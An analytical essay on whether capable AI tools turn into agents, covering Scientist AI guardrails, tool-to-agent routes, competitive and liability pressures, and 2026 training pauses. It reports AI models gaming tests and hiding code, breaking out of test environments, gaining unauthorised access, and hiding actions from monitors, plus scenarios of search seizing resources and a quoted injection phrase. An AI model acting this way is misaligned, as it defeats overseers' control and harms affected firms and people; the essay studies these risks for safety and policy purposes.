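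This calculation depends heavily on whether the mistakes are independent, although the theorem doesn't assume that they are. A single false belief, such as that it is harmless to encourage people to depend on a chatbot, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, R_shell could be about 1%, and even a C_bad of 50 would give a bound of only 50%. Neural networks learn general patterns, so many of their mistakes probably have a common cause.

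Measuring R_shell would also be difficult. Random parameters would almost never produce a Predictor as accurate as a trained one, so researchers can't sample Predictors at random and count the dangerous ones in the relevant bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

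They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards danger. That removes the most obvious reason for C_bad to be large, but training could still favour dangerous Predictors by chance if they shared a feature that reduces the loss. A simpler result in the paper doesn't use C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal probabilities, and the system is safe if the guardrail would be adequate with those probabilities. However, developers can't use this result to work out how safe a Predictor is after a particular amount of training.

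### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The bound is only one part of the case for safety, which also depends on the data, the guardrail and the scaffold.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The program that prepares the data separates claims from facts correctly | It records a false claim as a fact |
| The data and starting assumptions do not favour particular outcomes | Someone chooses the data to influence the Predictor's conclusions |
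| Training is consequence-invariant | Developers keep the version that users like best |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training does not make them much more common | One misunderstanding causes many harmful mistakes |
| The guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor gave ideal probabilities | The data contain too little about a hazard, or small risks add up |
| The scaffold follows explicit rules that people have checked | Part of the scaffold is a trained network that nobody can read |

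Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-preparation program must do, but have not provided a finished one. They also exclude several dangers from their argument. A person could use an honest Predictor to plan a crime. The Predictor could make mistakes because it had too little data or computing power. An attacker might find a question that gets past the guardrail, or several Predictors might interact in unexpected ways. The argument also doesn't show that an agent built on the Predictor would be safe, and many buyers will want such an agent.

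### Can ordinary code do the acting?

Bengio and colleagues consider an objection very similar to Gwern's. A competitive AI may have to run experiments, use tools and adapt as it works, so an AI that only predicts would lose to one that can. They reply that people or the scaffold can do these things while the Predictor still has no goals. Distinguishing the three senses of agency shows how much they concede with this reply.

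| System | Acts without approval | Training on consequences | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | No | No | No |
| Predictor with a scaffold that searches for information | Yes, but only to search | No | Only until it has an answer |
| Predictor with a scaffold that completes tasks | Yes | Not in the Predictor, but possibly elsewhere in the system | Yes, written into the scaffold |

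A system that completes tasks without approval is an agent, whichever part of it chooses the actions. The reply therefore accepts Gwern's economic point that people want AI to do things for them, but disputes his claim that the most intelligent part of the system must learn from the results of those actions.

For questions that need only information, the reply is convincing. To find the film director's birthplace in the earlier example, the scaffold could query the Predictor for the search that would reduce its uncertainty most. It would then run the search, add the result to the question and repeat until one answer had a probability above 95%. The Predictor's parameters would never change. This could even be safer than an ordinary agent that reads web pages. If a page contained the words "ignore your instructions", the system would record that the page contained them rather than treat them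 as a command.

Zhai and Shao's results suggest that a model also benefits from training in how to use tools. Bengio and colleagues allow a trained component to choose searches, provided that its training rewards better predictions rather than effects on the world. It could practise on questions whose answers were already in the data. Bengio and colleagues do not compare this approach with ordinary training in tool use, so its performance is unknown.

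Their rule may also allow much of what made reinforcement learning useful in mathematics. An Explainer could propose many proof sketches and learn which ones made a proven result look probable, much as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from its checked attempts. In both cases, the feedback comes from a fixed set of problems, not from what happens after someone uses an answer. But Bengio and colleagues do not test whether the Explainer would improve as much as R1-Zero did.

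The rule is a greater disadvantage in work where success depends on how the world responds. YouTube rewarded a recommender for viewing time. Developers could instead train a Scientist AI on past records to predict viewing time, and a scaffold could pick the video with the highest prediction. The developers could add the results to the training data for the next version. The Predictor would then learn a great deal about the consequences of recommendations without being rewarded for causing them.

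This method tends to select videos that the Predictor has overrated. Suppose 1,000 videos would each hold a viewer for 10 minutes, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The highest prediction would be about 13.2 minutes on average, so the scaffold would keep choosing overrated videos. An ideal Predictor would avoid this by allowing for its own uncertainty, but a real network only approximates the ideal. An agent that learns on the job can discover the mistake the same day, while the Predictor isn't retrained until its next version. The scaffold could reduce the delay by including the latest results in each question, as long as the Predictor made good use of them.

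Long plans cause a bigger problem because there are too many to check. With ten steps and ten options at each, a scaffold would have 10 billion plans to compare, which would take more than 30 years at a tenth of a second each. Another component would have to suggest a few promising plans.

An ordinary agent could make the suggestions, with the Predictor as its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues allow this, but the buyer would then be using an agent trained in the usual way. The developers could instead train a planning network. If they rewarded it when its plans succeeded in the world, they would bring back training on consequences, in a part of the system that people can't read like ordinary code. If they trained it only on records and simulations, it might not learn enough about unusual situations, like a self-driving car trained only to copy good drivers. The 2026 paper doesn't cover how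 to design such agents, so it doesn't settle whether a scaffold can match a trained agent at long tasks.

Finding good theories is a similar problem. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared it to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which measures height at one's current location. They proposed giving the system every theory that scientists already have, so that it would at least not overlook those. Finding a better one could still take a long search that might fail. An agent would face the same difficulty, but it could run an experiment as soon as it generated an idea.

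### Would it cost anything in capability?

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". It argues that training the Predictor to give honest probabilities makes it more accurate and also penalises the false safety judgments that a dangerous Predictor would need to make.

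This is plausible for the Predictor's answers, but customers care about more than accuracy. A guardrail that withholds harmless answers makes the product less useful. The ban on learning from the results of deployment may also make a system worse at its job, even if each probability is as accurate as the data allow.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the design can predict text as well as an ordinary language model. The Predictor could estimate the probability of statements such as "the next word in this text is *Paris*", and its estimates for all the possible words would together amount to the usual next-word prediction. They say this should be possible with the same kind of network, data and computing power. But they have not tested this, and the paper reports no trained Predictor.

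Even if they are right, this would only show that the Predictor can match a language model that has had only its first stage of training. Agents in 2026 also benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. To compete with them, Scientist AI would need its Explainer, tools and scaffold to provide similar gains without making each answer too slow or expensive.

The full design also requires developers to train the Predictor from scratch, because a ready-made language model may already have learned to imitate human aims. Developers who wanted the Predictor to match the strongest models would probably need a budget similar to those models'. A cheaper first test would be to train an existing language model further by the new method. Bengio and colleagues say that this could provide evidence about the method's safety and accuracy but would not meet the requirements of their safety argument.

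### A guardrail first, then an agent

Scientist AI could be useful long before it matches an agent. LawZero promotes it as a guardrail that would monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. Customers could keep their agents, so Scientist AI would compete with other checkers, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, rather than with the agents themselves. Its best selling point might be that it was trained differently from the agent it was checking, and so might make different mistakes.

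In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent might find a way around it. This requirement may be too strict for everyday errors, since a simple program can detect that a command would delete a database. It is more reasonable when an agent is trying to hide what it is doing, because the guardrail would have to understand a plan designed to look harmless.

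They planned to first adapt existing language models as guardrails, then replace them with a true Scientist AI. They also suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its own guardrails, could be a good starting point for a safer general agent. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions. If these extensions work, the Predictor could supply the intelligence for an agent whose goals people had written into the scaffold.

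Researchers could usefully compare three systems on the same long tasks with the same computing budget: an ordinary agent, the same agent with a Scientist AI guardrail, and a scaffold built on a Predictor. They would need to measure how many tasks each system completed, its time and cost, and the harm it did. If the third system completed nearly as many tasks as the first, Gwern's epistemic argument would be much weaker, even though the winning product would still be an agent.

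## Can a capable tool turn into an agent?

Scientist AI would have a Predictor with no goals inside a scaffold, and whoever writes the scaffold could give the whole system goals. People can turn any other capable tool into an agent the same way. Writers on AI risk have also described ways a tool could become an agent without anyone intending it.

| Route | What people have to do | What has to go wrong inside the tool |
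|---|---|---|
| Conversion: a program carries out the tool's advice | Write the program and run it | Nothing |
| Recommendation: the tool's best plan is to let it act | Accept the plan | Nothing, unless the plan hides this feature |
| Internal search: the tool acts in order to find its answer | Give the search access to something outside its own calculation | The search settles on harmful means that nobody requested |
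| Reliance: users follow the advice and the owner tunes it | Follow it, and keep the versions that raise use | Nothing |

### Putting a tool in a loop

Tallinn raised the possibility of conversion in May 2011, in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn released. He imagined a predictor that was powerful enough to improve itself but for some reason did not. He thought this arrangement inherently unstable, because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to the predictor. In his example, the program repeatedly asks which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. It needs only four steps:

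1. Describe the goal and the current situation to the tool.
2. Ask for the best next action.
3. Carry it out.
4. Add the result to the description and start again.

The predictor still only answers questions, but the whole system is an agent.

Twelve days later, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether he agreed that adding such a loop would be rather trivial. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He said a program that only sends data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person, but he thought it would probably find a way to overpower people.

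Karnofsky also doubted that owners would want to turn a tool into an agent. Connecting a car to Google Maps, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He thought a greedy owner would use the tool to plan a seizure of power but would be afraid to let it act by itself. That may be true of a would-be dictator, but it is a poor guide to how ordinary businesses behave. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in map software. He added that most software never asks permission. For example, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture because asking the driver would be more trouble than the advice was worth.

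One participant in a later forum discussion recalled that in June 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect GPT-3 to a command line, where a computer runs typed instructions, and try to make it work by itself. *plz-cli*, a small program built on GPT-3, shows how little it can take to turn a tool into an agent. The user describes a task, and GPT-3 writes a script to perform it. With the option "--force", or "-y", the program runs the script without asking for confirmation. It then stops, so it acts without approval but has no goal beyond that one task, though adding a loop would give it one.

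A loop doesn't make a tool competent, though. AutoGPT and similar programs, which ran language models in loops in 2023, did badly in their first public trials. But as in the earlier example of a 50-step proof, better accuracy at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. Developers may spend heavily on that accuracy just to produce better advice, but a customer who runs the improved model in the same loop can then have a much better agent.

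### When the best plan is to let the AI act

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool AI that gives good enough advice would recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence available. The AI is also an available resource, perhaps the most effective one, so for almost any goal the best plan would include letting the AI pursue it. This step might not be explicit. The plan could involve copying the software into another design, or arranging for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

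A tool could easily turn into an agent in an ordinary business. A firm might want the cheapest way to answer a million customer emails. If having staff check and send the tool's drafts costs $2 an email, and letting the tool reply directly costs 1 cent, an honest tool would rank direct replies first, because they would cost $10,000 in total instead of $2 million.

Armstrong went further and wrote that the tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent. That motive doesn't follow from how the tool ranks plans. Karnofsky's program scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, prints the best one and stops. A plan's score doesn't depend on whether anyone accepts the plan. A motive to persuade could arise if developers trained the tool on whether customers took its advice, but that would be a separate decision.

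A reader suggested telling the tool to do one limited thing and stop. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest one that turned it into an agent. The reader answered that if the task was to make a million paperclips and stop, the agent would also have to stop. This stopping condition limits how long the agent runs, but not what it does to make the paperclips.

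Developers could also exclude any plan in which the AI acts, but the rule would have to cover plans in which the AI's role is disguised. If a plan called for hiring temporary workers to carry out the tool's hourly instructions without reading them, for example, the tool would effectively be an agent. Armstrong said that his claim was certain only in a toy example, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would take much longer.

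### Search that has to manage itself

Karnofsky's main safeguard, separating calculating from executing, fails if the calculation itself involves dangerous actions. Nick Bostrom described how this might happen in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

A programmer gives a piece of software a test for success and leaves it to find a solution. If the problem is hard, the software first has to plan where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computing power, and it searches for a plan with a high enough chance of finding a solution in time. A sufficiently capable system might come up with a plan that starts by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. If it carried out that plan, it would do harm before it had any answer to show anyone. Bostrom concluded that it might then be better to build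 an agent openly, so that programmers could more easily see what criteria determined its behaviour.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky explains why a useful tool would need a sophisticated search. Karnofsky's sketch scores every action on a list, but even a route planner can't check every route. Yudkowsky would start with a standard method called A*, which always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

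f = g + h

where g is the travel time so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. A faster version multiplies h by a number w greater than 1. If h is never an overestimate, the resulting route takes at most w times as long as the best one. With w at 1.5, the planner might recommend a 60-minute route when the best takes 40. The answer therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on what the user wants.

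Harder problems need much more than a faster search. Yudkowsky notes that researchers took 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. They had to invent new algorithms and run them on a cluster of computers. A tool that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own programs.

Explaining the answer is also difficult, because any plan has countless effects and the tool has to choose which to mention. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A tool that did not know people valued their music might not mention the overwriting. Developers could make the tool choose whichever explanation gave the user the most accurate beliefs, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky called the instruction to make suggestions and not do anything "just more English",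 because nobody had turned it into a precise program.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that the tool could use a fixed procedure to display its plans and answer questions, with no goal of influencing the reader. He noted that Google Maps does not think as he does, yet its route map lets him understand its predictions. Yudkowsky thought this would be much harder with a more complex system. For instance, the winning entry in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, which made it hard to tell why it recommended a film. A fixed display removes one reason a tool might mislead people, but it can still leave out something they needed to know.

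Bostrom's scenario also requires access to the outside world. A search confined to one computer can't buy more computers, even if it plans to, unless it gains outside access. But many AI products already act while computing an answer, by searching the web and running code.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. This is a mild case of what Bostrom described, because the model used unintended means to finish an assigned task. It is weak evidence about a tool that can't run commands.

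### How drivers become a map's hands

A navigation service can affect the world without any hidden plan, because millions of people follow its directions. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Directions could have the same effect, as a standard example shows.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. If the drivers split evenly, each journey takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes.

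The service then finds a side street that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time to drive. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so the service sends everyone along both narrow roads. The journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than before, even though no driver could save time by ignoring the directions.

This gives the service great power over traffic, but not yet a goal. Gwern's "secret agent" reading depends on his assumption that Google tests different versions and keeps the ones people use most. He compares this to reinforcement learning, with different directions as the actions and use of the service as the reward. If complicated side-street routes made drivers more dependent on the app, the tests could favour those routes even though no engineer intended it.

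The goal would then lie in how the company chooses versions, so an engineer could read all of the map's code without finding it. Consequence-invariant training would rule out this method. Without feedback from the effects of the map's advice, training would not favour versions that steer drivers towards using the app more, though the map could still cause traffic jams.

### How predicting text can produce a goal

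Language models can behave like agents without any reward for achieving goals, because they learn to predict the writing of people who had goals.

Suppose a model reads the moves of a chess player who is equally likely to be strong or a beginner. A strong player makes a good move 80% of the time and a beginner 10% of the time, so the chance that the first move will be good is 45%. After three good moves, the probability that the player is strong is

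0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.1³) = 99.8%

The model should now give almost an 80% chance to another good move. If a program plays the moves to which the model gives the highest probability, it will play to win, even though nobody rewarded the model for winning. Similarly, if a text describes a five-step plan and says three steps are complete, the most likely continuation is the fourth step.

Researchers have used this deliberately. Gwern mentions Decision Transformer, a system that learns from recorded actions labelled with the rewards that followed. When someone asks it for a high reward, it predicts the actions that usually came before one.

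A goal learned this way depends on the text the model is given, so the same model will imitate someone with different aims if the opening changes. The model also does nothing between requests. Its first stage of training does not reward it for making its own predictions come true, because the next word in the training data is the same whatever it predicts. It might imitate a manipulative writer without itself aiming to manipulate the reader.

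But a scaffold can keep the model in character by repeating the goal at every step. This makes it even easier to turn a tool into an agent than Tallinn supposed. He expected the master program to need an explicit mathematical goal, but the owner of a language model can state the goal in a sentence.

### Does training for results make models more persistent?

*If Anyone Builds It* claims that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. There is good reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning would favour persistence unless developers penalised extra attempts. If each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success, a model that gives up after one failure earns its reward 20% of the time, while one that makes up to ten attempts earns it 89% of the time. Reinforcement learning could also reward a model for getting around a refused permission, if the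 training treated the refusal as just another obstacle.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides some evidence that a capable tool can turn into an agent, since it learned to check earlier steps and try other approaches. This made it more persistent within one question, which is useful in mathematics but doesn't imply that it would resist a person who told it to stop.

The website's own examples are less direct. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values or by altering the tests. Some users said it also hid such code in other files. The model was meeting the measured target instead of doing what the user wanted, which is worrying but isn't the same as persistence.

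The website also cites METR's finding that AIs can complete longer and longer tasks, and says that longer tasks require more initiative. But greater accuracy alone could produce the same trend. If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. A model that gets 99.9% right has about the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

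Anthropic's 2026 data on harmful actions in Claude Code don't settle the question either, because the company did not compare the models with versions that had less reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this better by running the same model in the same scaffold before and after reinforcement learning, and refusing it a permission halfway through a task. They could then count how often each version stopped, asked for help or looked for a way around the refusal.

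### Safe tools in many hands

Even if a developer proved that a tool had no motives, explained its plans fully and never acted while calculating, a customer could still put it in a loop that executes its plans. Karnofsky's separation of reporting from executing lets a careful owner keep the system as a tool, but it also makes it easy for someone else to add the execution.

The risk therefore depends on how many people have access. Suppose 1,000 firms use a tool, and each has a 1% chance per year of connecting it to something dangerous without adequate checks. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none does so in a year is about 1 in 23,000. Even if each firm's chance were only 0.1%, there would still be about a 63% chance that at least one did. The seller might not notice, because a request from an automated loop can look like a request from a person.

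## Can the pressure towards agents be resisted?

Even a cautious owner may turn a tool into an agent because a competitor has done so. This pressure could exist even if Gwern is wrong about what makes a system intelligent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take roughly this position in *From AGI to ASI*. They think high capability can in theory be separated from agency. But human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training a system and in supervising it afterwards. They therefore expect economic pressure to favour autonomy, and the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents.

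They make this prediction in a few sentences and do not estimate the pressure's strength. A simple game shows what that strength depends on.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth 20. If both use tools or both use agents, each sells 10. If only one uses an agent, it sells 15 and the other sells 5. Each agent also causes expected harm of 8, and its operator bears a share L of that harm while other people bear the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

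If the rival has a tool, a firm earns 10 with a tool and 15 − 8L with an agent. If the rival has an agent, the firm earns 5 with a tool and 10 − 8L with an agent. In both cases the agent brings in an extra 5 and costs 8L, so the firm earns more with an agent whenever L is below 5/8.

| Designs | Earnings at L = 0.25 | Earnings at L = 1 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use tools | 10 each | 10 each | 0 |
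| One agent, one tool | 13 for the agent's user, 5 for the other | 7 for the agent's user, 5 for the other | 8 |
| Both use agents | 8 each | 2 each | 16 |

At L = 0.25, each firm does better with an agent whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose agents and earn 8, although they would have earned 10 if both had kept their tools. Other people bear 12 of the 16 units of harm. At L = 1, both firms keep their tools.

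A firm gains by using an agent when L < g/h, where L is the share of the harm the firm must pay for, g is the extra sales the agent brings, and h is the expected harm. If L is zero, two firms with agents earn 10 each, the same as they would with tools. They therefore have no financial reason to want a limit on agents, even though outsiders suffer all the harm.

The game understates the benefits of agents because agents in it only move customers from one firm to another. If two agents doubled the market to 40, the total after subtracting the harm would be 24, compared with 20 for two tools, so keeping agents out would make society poorer.

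Real firms also compete for many years, which gives them a chance to cooperate. Suppose L is 0.25 and both firms agree to use tools, each threatening to switch to an agent permanently if the other does. A firm that cheats earns 13 in the first year and 8 a year after that, instead of 10 every year. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values a dollar next year at 60 cents or more today. If the other firm takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to 77 cents, so firms need less patience to keep an agreement when they can detect a breach quickly. The threat is useless if the first firm to cheat wins the whole market for good, as Karnofsky feared in 2011.

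A third firm that never joined the agreement could also enter with an agent and take customers from both. A foreign rival might pay less for the harm it causes. If the home firm pays for all the harm it causes and the foreign firm pays for only a tenth, the foreign firm uses an agent and earns 14.2, while the home firm keeps its tool and earns 5. The home country's rule halves the total harm but also halves the home firm's sales.

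### Making operators pay

Liability law can raise L by requiring firms to compensate the people they harm. It works less well for disasters, because a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance a year of causing $1 billion of damage, and its operator could pay at most $50 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the operator expects to pay only $500,000, so L is 0.05.

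Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year, and it might offer a discount to a firm that added automatic checks. But insurers base premiums on past accidents, and there are few records of rare ones. If 100 firms each had a 1% annual risk, there would be a 37% chance that none had an accident in a given year. An insurer might then conclude that the risk was only 0.1% and charge $1 million, which would make the agent seem cheaper than it is.

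Many accidents could also happen at once if thousands of firms relied on the same model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of agents could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would exceed the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised that November in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest share listing in history.

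Where liability does work, it may lead firms to choose safer agents instead of tools. In the game with L at 1, suppose automatic checks cost 1 and reduce an agent's expected harm from 8 to 3. A firm whose rival uses a tool would earn 15 − 1 − 3 = 11 with the checked agent and 10 with a tool, so it would choose the agent. This outcome serves the aim of reducing harm but not the aim of keeping people in charge.

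### Rules that require approval

A law could instead require every firm to have a person approve certain actions. Neither firm in the game could then win customers by dropping the reviewer, as long as the government could catch cheats. The law already works this way for drug trials.

If a law requires a human signature, people can sign without checking anything. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that its automatic classifier blocked, so such a law would have favoured the worse check. Inspectors could address this by planting dangerous requests and requiring firms to catch a minimum share of them. Many firms would then probably meet the standard with software, so lawmakers have to decide whether they want fewer accidents or human control. Fewer accidents may be enough for a chatbot that handles refunds, but if a system decides whom to arrest, people may want a human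 to be responsible even if the human makes more mistakes.

Genewein and colleagues list other instruments that governments already use or are developing, including licences for models trained with a lot of computing power, compulsory tests before release, and incident reporting. They cite research finding strong public support for regulation, even when the question mentioned possible delays to benefits. They also warn that developers may move to countries with weaker rules. However, a country can apply its rules to everyone who sells there, which protects its own firms in the home market but not abroad.

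Gwern concedes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such laws could hold agents back, as could the fear that many systems might fail together, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones. But he insists that "the pressure will always be there". This view is reasonable, but it makes his thesis harder to test, because he can explain any country that keeps to tool AIs by saying that something held the pressure back. It is more useful to ask how much people lose by resisting the pressure, and how long they can bear the loss.

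### Customers who want control

Some of the restraint may come from customers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses have good reason to avoid AI they can't control, because it makes costly mistakes. They also expect AI to spread slowly enough for companies and laws to adapt. On this view, AI may change society about as much as the internet did, and approving each action is only one of many ways to control it. Firms can also limit an agent's access, monitor it and shut it down.

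In the game, customers' caution reduces g. If the firm using an agent won 12 of the 20 in sales instead of 15, g would be 2 and the agent would be worth using only when L was below 0.25. A firm that bore 30% of the harm would then choose a tool instead of the agent it would have chosen in the original game.

Some evidence suggests that customers are cautious about agents. Firms still tend to confine them to a few departments, and programmers often reject the plans that Claude Code presents. But many programmers have accepted automatic checks in place of permission prompts, so customers seem to want control over what an agent is trying to do more than over each step.

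Buyers also can't be relied on to protect other people from their agents. A company that buys a sales agent will notice if the agent insults customers or gives away products. It has less reason to care if the agent fills strangers' inboxes with junk, unless the strangers can complain to someone with power over the company. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Gwern is therefore strongest where the buyer suffers from the agent's mistakes. Protecting other people depends more on liability.

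Competition for staff could have a similar effect. Anthropic tells recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that it works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a company encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. Candidates may also exaggerate how much they care about a practice to get the job.

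### Weapons that choose for themselves

Restraint is hardest in war. An army that loses may lose everything, so g is very large, and armies seldom face consequences for the harm they do to the other side. Genewein and colleagues describe a theory in which states that adopt more powerful technology tend to survive and expand, while states that refuse it lose influence or disappear. On this theory, rivalry would over time favour such technology whether or not it made people better off, and could override attempts at regulation.

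Some kinds of fighting can be too fast for a person to approve each action. Suppose ten missiles, each travelling a kilometre a second, appear 20 kilometres from a ship. An officer who took 10 seconds to approve each interception could approve only two before the missiles arrived. A navy can still keep some human control by having the officer authorise the defence system beforehand, for example to shoot at incoming missiles in a particular area for the next hour. The same arrangement is much harder to justify for attacks on people, where the decision is often less urgent and a mistake may kill civilians.

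Gwern cites press reports that the US Air Force was struggling to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and that the workload was leading human overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them. He writes that by 2019 the Pentagon, after insisting that it would never use fully autonomous drones, had begun to discuss weapons that people could only audit afterwards. This is good evidence of pressure towards agents, but it doesn't show that the air force had stopped requiring human decisions. One pilot might also oversee several drones.

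US policy allows such a change. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons, but the directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want more autonomy in their weapons. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers have built drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight. A pilot has usually chosen the target by then, but once the link is cut, nobody can call off the attack if a child walks into the street.

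Armies also have selfish reasons to be careful. A faulty weapon may kill their own soldiers, and an enemy who finds one weakness in a drone's software may be able to disable or capture thousands of identical drones. Commanders therefore have a reason to test autonomous weapons, but they may not have time. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races push people to deploy systems before testing them adequately. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement.

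### The pauses of 2026

The leading AI companies are under intense competitive pressure, so their behaviour in 2026 is a useful test of whether it can be resisted. The year began with a move away from restraint, when Anthropic removed a pledge from its safety policy in February. It had promised to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards.

A series of security incidents followed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. In September, another OpenAI model gained unauthorised internet access during training. Both companies stopped some of their work that year.

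| Start | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | About two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training its most capable models, and using them with tools | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | Until January at the earliest |

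Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August. Its September pause is especially relevant to Gwern's argument because it covered internal use of tools as well as training. For 11 days, OpenAI allowed its most capable models at most to answer questions, which in effect made them tool AIs again.

The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will now block internet access while training its most advanced models until it believes it has adequate safeguards. The models can still learn by acting inside a closed environment, so OpenAI keeps much of the benefit that Gwern described while reducing the risk to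 other people. It may lose some of the benefit of training on live websites.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

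These pauses show that a company can stop for a while without being ruined. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it grows by about 7% in 11 days and 30% in six weeks. A rival that kept working would gain something, but probably not enough to win the market. A company that had let its agents break into other firms also had its own reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust.

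Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He had decided that the next model needed higher safety standards than the company could yet meet. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company continued smaller research projects, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

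### From pauses to agreements

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps to slow the whole industry. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if other companies did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast their models improved. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

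In the game, the evaluators would shorten the time it takes to notice cheating. The second step may be illegal without government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also warned that authoritarian states might secretly break an agreement.

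Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 29 September leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that promised internal controls and outside audits, but nobody could enforce it in court. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a column from the news site Axios, says that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

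On 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic would begin with an experimental wait of 14 days. The game predicts this difference, because a company will accept a longer delay when its rivals have to accept it too.

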